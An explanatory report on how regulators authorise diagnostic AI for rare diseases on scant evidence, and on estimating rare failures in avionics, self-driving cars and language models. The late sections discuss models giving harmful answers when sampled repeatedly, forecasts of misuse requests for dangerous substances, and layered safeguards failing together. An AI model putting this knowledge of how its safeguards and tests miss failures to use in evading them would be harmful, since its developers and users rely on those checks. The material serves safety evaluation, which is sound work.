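A developer with results from solved cases, registries or a trial with physicians still needs permission to sell the tool as a medical device. US, EU and UK law set no minimum number of test patients. Regulators ask whether the evidence is good enough for the tool's claimed use. All three jurisdictions have some way to accept less evidence when patients are scarce.

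### The Humanitarian Device Exemption

The US Congress created the Humanitarian Device Exemption in 1990 because makers of devices for rare conditions could seldom find enough patients to prove that the devices worked. It covers devices for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. Until December 2016 the limit was fewer than 4,000, according to FDA's *Humanitarian Use Device (HUD) Designation Program*. FDA generally reads the device limit as new cases in a year, whereas the threshold of 200,000 people in US drug law counts everyone living with a disease.

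The developer goes through two stages.

1. **Designation.** The developer asks FDA's Office of Orphan Products Development to confirm that the device fits the limit, and supplies evidence on the number of people involved. Where published figures are inadequate, FDA's *Humanitarian Use Device (HUD) Designations* (2019) recommends consulting at least three independent experts. The office has 45 days to respond.
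2. **Application.** The developer then applies for permission to sell the device, and FDA has 75 days to review the application. Under FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption (HDE) Program* (2019), the probable benefit must outweigh the risk, taking account of existing alternatives. No comparable device may be available, unless it too has a humanitarian exemption or is still under investigation.

The developer of a humanitarian use device does not have to give the usual "reasonable assurance" that the device is effective. *Humanitarian Use Devices*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the developer to submit all the relevant clinical experience it can reasonably obtain, favourable or not, instead of full clinical studies. The FDA can still refuse a device that it finds ineffective or that lacks reasonable assurance of safety.

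This concession probably helps makers of diagnostic software less than makers of implants. An implant can injure a patient whether or not it works, so its safety and its effectiveness are partly separate questions. Software that reads a scan harms patients almost entirely by giving wrong answers, so a developer can hardly show that it is safe without showing how often it is wrong, which again requires patients.

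Approval also brings restrictions. The label must state, "The effectiveness of this device for this use has not been demonstrated." A review board or local committee must approve the device's use at each hospital. The developer can profit only in certain cases, for example if the device is for a disease that occurs in children and is labeled for them. If the price is above $250, an accountant or a responsible person at the company must confirm that it does not exceed costs. NIH's *Humanitarian Use Devices* warns that many insurers regard these devices as experimental, and advises developers to use the ordinary 510(k) route if they can.

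### Who counts towards the 8,000

For a diagnostic device, FDA counts everyone the device would test in a year, including people who test negative. If a disease has 50 known patients in the United States and doctors diagnose five more each year, a device to treat it would be far below the limit, but whether a diagnostic device qualifies depends on how doctors would use it.

| Use of the tool | People tested in a year | Within the limit? |
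|---|---|---|
| Confirming the disease once a specialist suspects it | 200 (assumed) | Yes |
| Testing every child with a symptom that common illnesses also cause | 30,000 (assumed) | No |
| Screening all newborns | About 3.6 million | No |

FDA gives newborn screening as an example of a use that does not qualify, however rare the disease. It also warns that a test for people with certain symptoms may not qualify if common conditions cause the same symptoms. It is harder to decide whom to count when software searches health records, since no one comes in for a test. If FDA counted everyone whose record the software scored, one family practice with 10,000 patients would exceed the limit.

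The rule has a sound purpose, because nearly everyone exposed to a screening tool's errors is free of the disease. A tool with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 36,000 newborns a year to find at most five with this disease. Even if the same tool were used on only 8,000 people, five of them ill, it would raise about 80 false flags. But the rule excludes tools that could find undiagnosed patients and admits those that confirm what a specialist already suspects.

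The rules are also written for devices that address one disease at a time. Developers need a new designation and a new application for each indication they add, which is unworkable for a system like DeepRare that can name thousands of diseases.

No AI diagnostic appears to have used the exemption. FDA's *Listing of CDRH Humanitarian Device Exemptions*, which runs to December 2025, consists mostly of implants and treatments. Seven entries are laboratory or breath tests, and FDA describes none of them as AI. Only one of the seven, a 2004 breath test for heart transplant rejection, helps doctors make a diagnosis. The others are mostly used to select patients for a drug or monitor people already diagnosed.

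### The ordinary American routes

| Route | When it applies | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one, its predicate |
| De Novo | The device is of a new type, with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, under conditions that FDA writes for the new type |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies |

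A tool that FDA accepts through De Novo can serve as the predicate for later 510(k) applications. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on an FDA list, or 96%, took the 510(k) route. Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, found 1,614 entries on FDA's list in September 2026, though FDA cautions that the list is incomplete.

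Alongside these routes, FDA grants breakthrough designation to devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly disabling conditions. Developers get earlier advice and faster review. They must still meet the same legal standard, but FDA may let them collect more of the data after the device is on sale.

### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, a breakthrough-designated device made by the California company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). IPF is a scarring of the lungs that has no known cause and that doctors often confuse with other lung diseases. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* is unusually frank about the evidence for the device.

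The test set had 300 patients with scarring or inflammation of the lungs, 83 of them with IPF, from hospitals that had supplied no data for building the tool. A group of specialists made the reference diagnoses from all available information, including tissue samples. A separate panel of five experts diagnosed the same patients without seeing any invasive test results.

Only 137 of the patients had scans as detailed as the label now requires. The published percentages imply that 40 of these had IPF.

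| | Fibresolve | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 40 patients with IPF | 22 | 8 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 55% (39% to 71%) | 20% (9% to 36%) |
| Wrongly flagged, of 97 without IPF | 17 | 5 |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 82% (73% to 89%) | 95% (88% to 98%) |
| Positive predictive value (95% interval) | 56% (40% to 72%) | 62% (32% to 86%) |

Fibresolve found 14 more patients with IPF than the panel did, but it also produced 12 more false positives. Only eight of the patients with scan slices exactly 3 mm thick had IPF. Fibresolve flagged five of them, so the interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from 24% to 91%.

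Imvaria had decided in advance that the tool's specificity had to exceed 80% and its sensitivity had to be no worse than the panel's. The tool met both goals on the full 300 patients, but FDA objected that the goals favoured it. The panel had followed strict guidelines and called IPF only when the scan was unmistakable, so its sensitivity was easy to match. The specificity goal was a fixed 80%, although the panel had reached 96%. The scans also dated from 2005 to 2018, and later guidelines allow doctors to diagnose IPF from less typical scans.

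FDA authorised the tool anyway, finding "a small probable benefit" and giving weight to the difficulty of diagnosing IPF. Fibresolve reports only "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive", and its label warns that it cannot rule the disease out. FDA relied heavily on the review that follows a flag, in which a team of specialists is supposed to discuss the patient before anyone acts on the result. This review should catch many false flags. FDA also ordered a post-market study of the tool's performance on modern scans.

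### EchoGo Amyloidosis and neuropacs

EchoGo Amyloidosis, from the British company Ultromics, analyses heart ultrasound videos for signs of cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. FDA (2024) cleared it through the 510(k) route for people aged 65 and over with heart failure. Its predicate was another Ultromics program, which detects a form of heart failure. FDA accepted the two tools as substantially equivalent, although they look for different diseases. Both analyse the same view of the heart and give a doctor supplementary information.

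The evidence for Ultromics' EchoGo Amyloidosis came from 415 patients with the disease and 749 without it, at 15 sites, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that catalogues FDA submissions. Its reported sensitivity was 84.5% and its reported specificity was 89.7%. If those figures cover every patient, the exact 95% confidence intervals are about 81% to 88% for sensitivity and 87% to 92% for specificity, much narrower than Fibresolve's.

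However, the test set consisted of known cases and controls, and 36% of them had the disease. At that prevalence, about 82% of flags would be correct. In a clinic where 5% of older heart-failure patients had the disease, about 30% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. A 30% rate may be acceptable for a tool that only refers people for further tests.

Neuropacs uses brain scans to distinguish Parkinson's disease from two rarer conditions that resemble it, multiple system atrophy and progressive supranuclear palsy. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo pathway in April (FDA, 2026). A study at 21 centres included 99 patients with Parkinson's, 97 with progressive supranuclear palsy and 53 with multiple system atrophy (Parkinson's News Today, *MRI-AI model may help distinguish Parkinson's, atypical parkinsonism*). The c statistic was 0.96 or higher (Hall, 2026).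 Some uncertainty remains because the smallest group had only 53 patients. If the tool had recognised 48 of them, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 79% to 97%.

Because neuropacs can choose only among three diseases, a patient with a fourth would get a wrong answer. FDA addressed this by limiting the tool's labelled use to patients whose doctors have ruled out all other causes of the symptoms. This protects patients if doctors can rule out those causes reliably, but some of them are also hard to recognise.

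Each of the three tools was tested on at least 40 patients with each disease it is meant to identify. The companies could find that many because the diseases are uncommon rather than ultra-rare, so FDA's decisions on these tools are a poor guide to how it would treat a tool tested on five patients.

### The European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation covers diagnostic software that analyses scans, photographs or symptoms, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers software that analyses results from blood or tissue samples. Developers of software that informs diagnosis usually need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has approved to check devices.

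In June 2024 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, published MDCG 2024-10, its guidance on orphan devices. A device can qualify if it is for a condition that presents in no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU, and if either the existing alternatives are inadequate or the device is expected to offer a clinical benefit over them. The limit works out at about 2.7 people per 100,000, close to the American limit of 2.4.

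Read literally, the EU definition counts people with the condition, so a diagnostic tool might qualify even if doctors used it on many more people. A notified body would still have to weigh the harm to people the tool wrongly flagged.

The EU guidance lets a developer sell a device with limited clinical data, but the developer has to justify the gaps, plan how to fill them after the device goes on sale, and tell users about them. Unlike the American exemption, the guidance is an interpretation of the ordinary rules, so the developer must still show that the device is safe and performs as intended. The developer can ask the EU's expert panels for advice on whether its data will be enough.

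MDCG 2024-10 interprets the Medical Device Regulation, so it does not directly help the developer of a tool that reads gene sequences or methylation data. Under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, that developer must show that the marker is linked to the disease, that the test measures it accurately, and that the result identifies patients. The regulation requires a clinical performance study for the last of these unless the developer can justify relying on other data, such as published results or experience from routine testing. Hospitals can make and use their own tests without a certificate, subject to conditions. For an ultra-rare disease this may be the only practical route, because few companies would pay to certify a test that laboratories run a handful of times a year.

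In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising both regulations. The proposal would add provisions for orphan devices to the law and give their developers easier access to advice and priority in review. That would give the concessions a firmer legal basis than guidance, which notified bodies can apply differently.

The AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that a notified body has to assess, which it treats as high-risk. The developer must manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and declare the system's accuracy. The test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It is unclear how a developer with five test patients could show that they are representative, and regulators will have to decide what counts as sufficient.

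Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Its December proposal on medical devices would move both device regulations to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would not apply directly.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under 2002 rules that implement older EU law and let manufacturers of much diagnostic software declare their own products compliant. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also accepts many devices with EU certificates. It can authorise a non-compliant device on humanitarian grounds when a patient has no alternative, but this route suits a custom implant better than software that many doctors will use. The MHRA has run a trial scheme, the AI Airlock, in which developers and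 regulators work out together how to test AI devices that fit the existing rules badly.

Permission to sell a tool does not mean the National Health Service will pay for it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the service on what is worth buying, has an evidence standards framework for digital products, which it extended to AI in 2022. NICE asks for more evidence as the potential harm rises, and diagnostic tools are in the highest-risk group. Developers of these tools should supply a study of accuracy or clinical benefit and show that their tool works in a setting like the health service.

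NICE also runs early value assessments, in which it can recommend a promising product for use while the developer collects more data. For a rare disease, this could be more useful than a single decision if the data collection is realistic.

### Conditions after authorisation

In each of these systems, regulators can accept weak evidence now in return for better evidence later. A company with a humanitarian exemption has to send FDA periodic reports on its clinical experience with the device, with an updated estimate of how many people the device tests. If one copy of the device serves many patients, as software does, the company has to estimate how many people the device has diagnosed. FDA can withdraw the approval if the device no longer qualifies. For Fibresolve, FDA intends to use the follow-up study to update the accuracy figures on the label.

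For the rarest diseases, later evidence arrives slowly. If doctors diagnose five new patients a year and use the tool on half of them, the company will need almost 12 years to collect 29 patients, the smallest number that could show a sensitivity above 90%, and only if the tool is right about all of them. Combining results from several countries would help, especially through federated evaluation, but a company that earns little from the tool has little reason to organise it.

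The follow-up data are also prone to verification bias, because doctors seldom test people the tool did not flag. A regulator who asks only for "real-world performance" may therefore get a good estimate of positive predictive value but an inflated estimate of sensitivity. Testing the tool on stored samples or scans from patients diagnosed without it would avoid this.

Software also changes after approval. In November 2025, FDA cleared a version of Fibresolve with a predetermined change control plan (Innolitics, *Fibresolve (with PCCP)*). In such a plan, the developer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If FDA agrees, the developer can make those updates without a new application. This suits a tool that adds newly discovered diseases each year. However, a developer with 40 patients will soon have tested many versions on the same people, which makes it more likely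 that one does well by chance.

### Synthetic evidence

None of the authorisations described here relied on synthetic patients. For neuropacs, FDA requires tests that use data from the intended patient population, collected "under anticipated conditions of use". The Fibresolve order has similar wording, and both sets of conditions also apply to later devices of the same type. Synthetic scans could hardly meet these conditions as the main evidence, although a developer might use them to show, for example, how the tool responds to a noisier scanner.

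The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines clinical data as information on safety or performance that comes from using a device, through clinical investigations, published studies or experience in practice. A notified body would therefore probably treat a test on simulated patients as supporting laboratory evidence rather than clinical data.

FDA may become more specific about the evidence it accepts. Its scientists have released ScoreCard for judging synthetic images but have not set a pass mark. The agency's draft guidance on AI devices covers humanitarian exemptions as well as the ordinary routes, according to Innolitics' copy of the text. FDA still lists the final version among the lower-priority topics on its guidance agenda.

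### Chatbots without authorisation

Doctors and patients can also ask a general-purpose chatbot what a set of symptoms might mean. FDA's authority over software depends largely on the software's intended use (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). FDA probably could not regulate software that only transcribes a doctor's notes, but it could regulate the same software as a device if it suggested diagnoses. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and does not promote it for diagnosis can therefore argue that the chatbot is not a medical device. EU law also relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

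US law has a second exclusion, for software that supports health professionals' decisions. It can cover a program that suggests diagnoses from written records if the doctor can check the basis of each suggestion and does not have to rely on the suggestion. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. A tool like RaDaR, which reads notes and lists possible diseases, might therefore need no authorisation for use by American doctors, depending on how its maker presents it.

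Imvaria had to publish intervals for subgroups as small as five patients, while the maker of a chatbot that thousands of doctors consult about the same disease may not have to give regulators any evidence. General models now compete strongly with specialised tools, as GPT-5's results on the RareLens cases showed. If regulators demand too much of specialised tools, some doctors will instead use a chatbot that nobody has tested on the disease.

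Authorisation does not guarantee a benefit. Prof. Valmed is legal for medical use in the EU, but the ALLIANCE trial found no clear gain in accuracy from it.

### How low the threshold should be

Supporters of lower thresholds can point out that most rare diseases have far fewer known patients than the 299 needed to show a sensitivity above 99%, so ordinary standards are impossible to meet. Patients already wait years for a diagnosis, and a tool of uncertain accuracy may still be better than what they have now. Some companies object to the review process more broadly. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a petition to exempt certain radiology software from premarket review, on the grounds that the burdensome process leads manufacturers to sell narrower versions of their products in the United States. The petition concerns mainstream radiology,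 where patients are plentiful, so it offers little support for a special rule for rare diseases.

Opponents reply that the existing evidence is already thin. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) cites a review of 691 FDA-cleared AI devices, in which 1.6% reported data from a randomised trial, fewer than 1% reported effects on patients' health, and 5.8% were later recalled, mostly for software faults. An AI that does well on selected images may also do worse in the clinic, as CC-Cruiser did. Showing this took a trial with hundreds of children, which nobody could run for an ultra-rare disease. A company may also lose interest in further studies once it can sell the product.

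Much of this disagreement is about how doctors use the tool's result. If a tool only flags people for a genetic test, a false flag does limited harm, and the developer can measure specificity precisely. Sensitivity remains uncertain, but low sensitivity matters little if doctors do not take the absence of a flag as reassurance. A regulator could then reasonably demand strong evidence on specificity, accept weak evidence on sensitivity, and require a label like Fibresolve's that forbids using the tool to rule the disease out.

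That bargain fails for tools that choose between diseases, because each wrong answer misses one disease and wrongly names another. It also fails when the answer leads directly to surgery or a toxic drug. For those uses, the shortage of patients is a reason to require an independent confirmatory test before treatment. If no such test exists, there is a strong case for refusing authorisation until more patients are available, which may never happen for some diseases.

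## Rare failures in other high-stakes fields and in AI evaluation

Aircraft engineers faced a shortage of test evidence long before developers of diagnostic software did. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This target is less extreme than it sounds because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a critical system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. The harder problem is showing that software meets the target.

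### Testing software to one failure in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such a test would take. They were engineers at NASA, and they used a standard formula:

expected test time = mean time to failure × failures observed / copies on test

If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years. A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, so a satisfactory test would take even longer.

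Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractically long test. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures and leave the rare ones. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

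Testing can take less time for software that handles few inputs. A flight-control program receives about ten a second. If a program received one a day and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 1.3 years. Diagnostic software is closer to the second program because a hospital's computers can process a year's patients quickly, but faster computers do not supply more patients with a known diagnosis.

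Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by asking what an observer should expect after a run without failures. For someone with no earlier knowledge of the system, the answer is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 such hours, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. An observer can come out of a 1,000-hour test with even odds of a million more failure-free hours only if they thought this almost as likely before the test.

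Engineers therefore rely heavily on other grounds for confidence, such as simple designs and small changes to systems that already have a good record. Littlewood and Strigini think these help less with software than with machinery, because a tiny change in a program can have large effects. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but its guidance states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

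### The 275 million miles

Self-driving cars have an easier target, because the comparison is with human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that their rate was no higher. If F is the failure rate per mile and C is the confidence required, the number of miles is:

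n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

This calculation is the rule of three with miles in place of patients. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. The table also applies the report's formulas to more common events.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no event | Miles needed to measure the rate to within 20% |
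|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The software researcher Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's calculation for 8.8 billion miles silly because it assumed only 100 cars. By his figures, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can prove before it may put that many cars on the road. He compared this with certifying airliners. Accident statistics later show that most types were safe, but at certification the regulator has to judge whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions.

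Large fleets have since produced evidence of this later kind. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis, which had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

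Deaths are still hard to assess. By September 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and, by the company's calculation, had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). At the average human rate, that distance would produce about three deaths. It is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock's formula requires if nobody died, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The formula also assumes that the cars stayed the same throughout, whereas companies keep updating their software.

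### Conservative Bayesian inference

Companies have some evidence about a car's safety before they put it on the road, and the 275-million-mile figure leaves that evidence out. A Bayesian calculation can include it as a prior, but a full prior requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few analysts can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only what the evidence supports, such as "we are 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers". As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the method then updates every prior that fits this statement with the test results and keeps the least favourable answer.

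Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. The least favourable prior puts 90% of its probability at exactly 100 times safer than human drivers. It puts the other 10% just above the human death rate because, among cars that are too dangerous, the ones closest to the human rate are the most likely to complete a test without a death. The table shows the update after 69 million miles with no deaths.

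| | Cars 100 times safer than humans | Cars slightly worse than humans |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the test | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of 69 million miles with no death | 99% | 47% |
| Product of the two | 0.893 | 0.047 |
| Confidence after the test | 95% | 5% |

The last row divides each product by the sum of the products. Strong prior confidence has cut the required miles from 275 million to 69 million. If the company had been only 10% confident at the start, it would have needed 476 million.

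The same calculation works for a diagnostic tool. Suppose results on related diseases make a developer 80% confident that a tool's sensitivity is at least 99%, and the developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that it is above 90%. The tool would have to recognise 17 of 17 patients, instead of the 29 of 29 needed without prior evidence. If the developer were only 50% confident before testing, the tool would have to recognise 31 of 31.

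The test does little to check the prior, because cars slightly worse than human drivers would complete the 69 million miles without a death almost half the time. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the prior. After years of work on the method, Strigini similarly concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that without this assumption, further successes can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. Even good software should eventually fail in a long enough series of independent tests, so a very long run of successes may suggest that the tests are correlated.

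### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models test them on thousands or millions of queries before release, and users then send billions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in 100 million. A test on a million prompts would probably miss the problem, but it would arise about 100 times in 10 billion real prompts.

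Testing a model on only one answer per query can also miss failures, because its answers vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced only its most likely reply. When it produced 10,000 sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

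Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their four-step method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

1. For each test query, measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, even if p is tiny.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p).
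3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = a × score + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. The forecast for the worst of n queries is a score of −(ln n + b)/a.

In the example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the line supplies the others.

| Share of queries | Probability of the behaviour on a query at that level | Source |
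|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Between the first two rows, the number of zeros falls by a third, from six to four. A straight line on this scale means it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. Nobody in the test saw the behaviour, but the forecast is that a few users in every 100,000 will send a query that produces it fairly often.

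Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

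These results come from favourable conditions. The larger sets were at most a few hundred times the size of the smaller ones in most tests, and the same program wrote the queries in both. Real users ask things that testers did not think of, and people trying to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, although risk estimates from one set of queries still predicted the risk on unseen ones.

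Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. A forecast can fall short when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears in use. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary prompts, however carefully the tester fits it. A test set of five patients has the same defect if none of them has the mild form of the disease.

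One proposal is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 in one artificial setting and about 60 in another, but only by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. If the training prompts also lack the dangerous kind of prompt, the developer still has no evidence about it.

Another approach is to make the test resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers took users' conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details, had the new model write the next reply and checked it for misbehaviour. A developer can publish the expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with what users later encounter. This is much like replaying patients' old hospital visits and has a similar gap, because old conversations cannot include uses that only a more capable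 model makes possible.

### Measuring a proxy

When a feared event has never happened and nobody could ethically stage it, researchers measure a proxy, a safer event whose likelihood should rise and fall with that of the feared event.

One fear is that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices learn the laboratory skills involved. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either only the internet or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carries the gene for a fluorescent protein.

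The main measure was completing all three of those tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because only nine of the 153 people succeeded, the trial gave no more information about AI's effect than a much smaller trial with higher success rates would have.

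Hong and colleagues recovered some information in two ways that would also suit a rare-disease study. They pooled the tasks in a hierarchical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also counted intermediate steps, which many more people completed, and the group with AI was ahead on 21 of the 22.

The proxy also differs from the feared event. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did separate tasks instead of a whole project. The models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Better laboratory skills might make little difference if obtaining materials is the main obstacle. A more determined person with a newer model might also gain far more than these students did.

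### Safety cases and their critics

A developer with several kinds of partial evidence still has to reach one decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Britain's Ministry of Defence has required software contractors to provide a document of this kind, starting with their bids, and AI researchers have adapted the idea to advanced models. A case for releasing a language model might look like this.

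| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds little to what a malicious novice could already do | Capability tests, trials with novices | Skilled users get more from the model than the novices did |
| Safeguards block most harmful requests | Attacks by testers, forecasts of rare failures | The tests lack the kind of request that gets through |
| The company would detect misuse in time | Exercises with staged misuse | The harm occurs before anyone acts |

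The advantage over a single test score is that a reviewer can see which claim is weakest and ask for better evidence on it.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that combining different kinds of evidence could do much to show that a system is very highly reliable, and complained that engineers usually combined it informally and unconvincingly. A proper Bayesian combination of a good development record and a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Even if a team's previous eight products all met the standard, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance that the next one will at only (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%.

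Arguments that rely on several layers of protection are also weaker if the layers tend to fail on the same inputs. If three safeguards each fail on 1% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million requests. But if one request in 1,000 is so unusual that each safeguard has a 50% chance of missing it, all three miss about one request in 8,000, which is 125 times as many. Littlewood and Strigini describe this pattern in programs that separate teams wrote for the same task, where an input that defeats one version is probably difficult for the others too. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment can establish independence at the reliability that critical systems need.

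People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, partly because those involved already assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. A safety case for AI needs reviewers who are free to reject it, especially when the company that wrote it will profit from the AI's release.

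### Which lessons carry over from rare disease

Several methods for validating diagnostic AI on rare diseases apply directly to AI evaluation. Developers can hold out whole diseases to see how a diagnostic tool handles unfamiliar ones. An AI company could remove one kind of harmful request from its test set, make its forecast from the rest, and check the forecast against the requests it removed. Near-identical prompts, like siblings in a patient sample, should not count as separate evidence. Program-written queries have the same weakness as synthetic patients, however many a company produces.

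Weak evidence for a diagnostic AI is easier to accept when the disease is rare, because a gene test or a specialist can usually confirm the diagnosis before treatment begins. A wrong suggestion can do serious harm, but normally to one patient or family, and doctors can learn from it.

Evaluators cannot check a test for catastrophic failure this way, because no past cases exist to show whether it would have predicted one, and they need the evidence before the first case occurs. Copies of one AI model also share the same faults, so a flaw that one person discovers may be exploitable in all of them at once. Unlike diseases, people trying to misuse a model search for the cases a test has missed.

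Watching for warning signs during a limited release is the closest substitute for confirmation. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour across user queries and using it to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. The company could then withdraw the model before the failure occurs. This works only for failures whose warning signs build up gradually and that someone has thought to measure.
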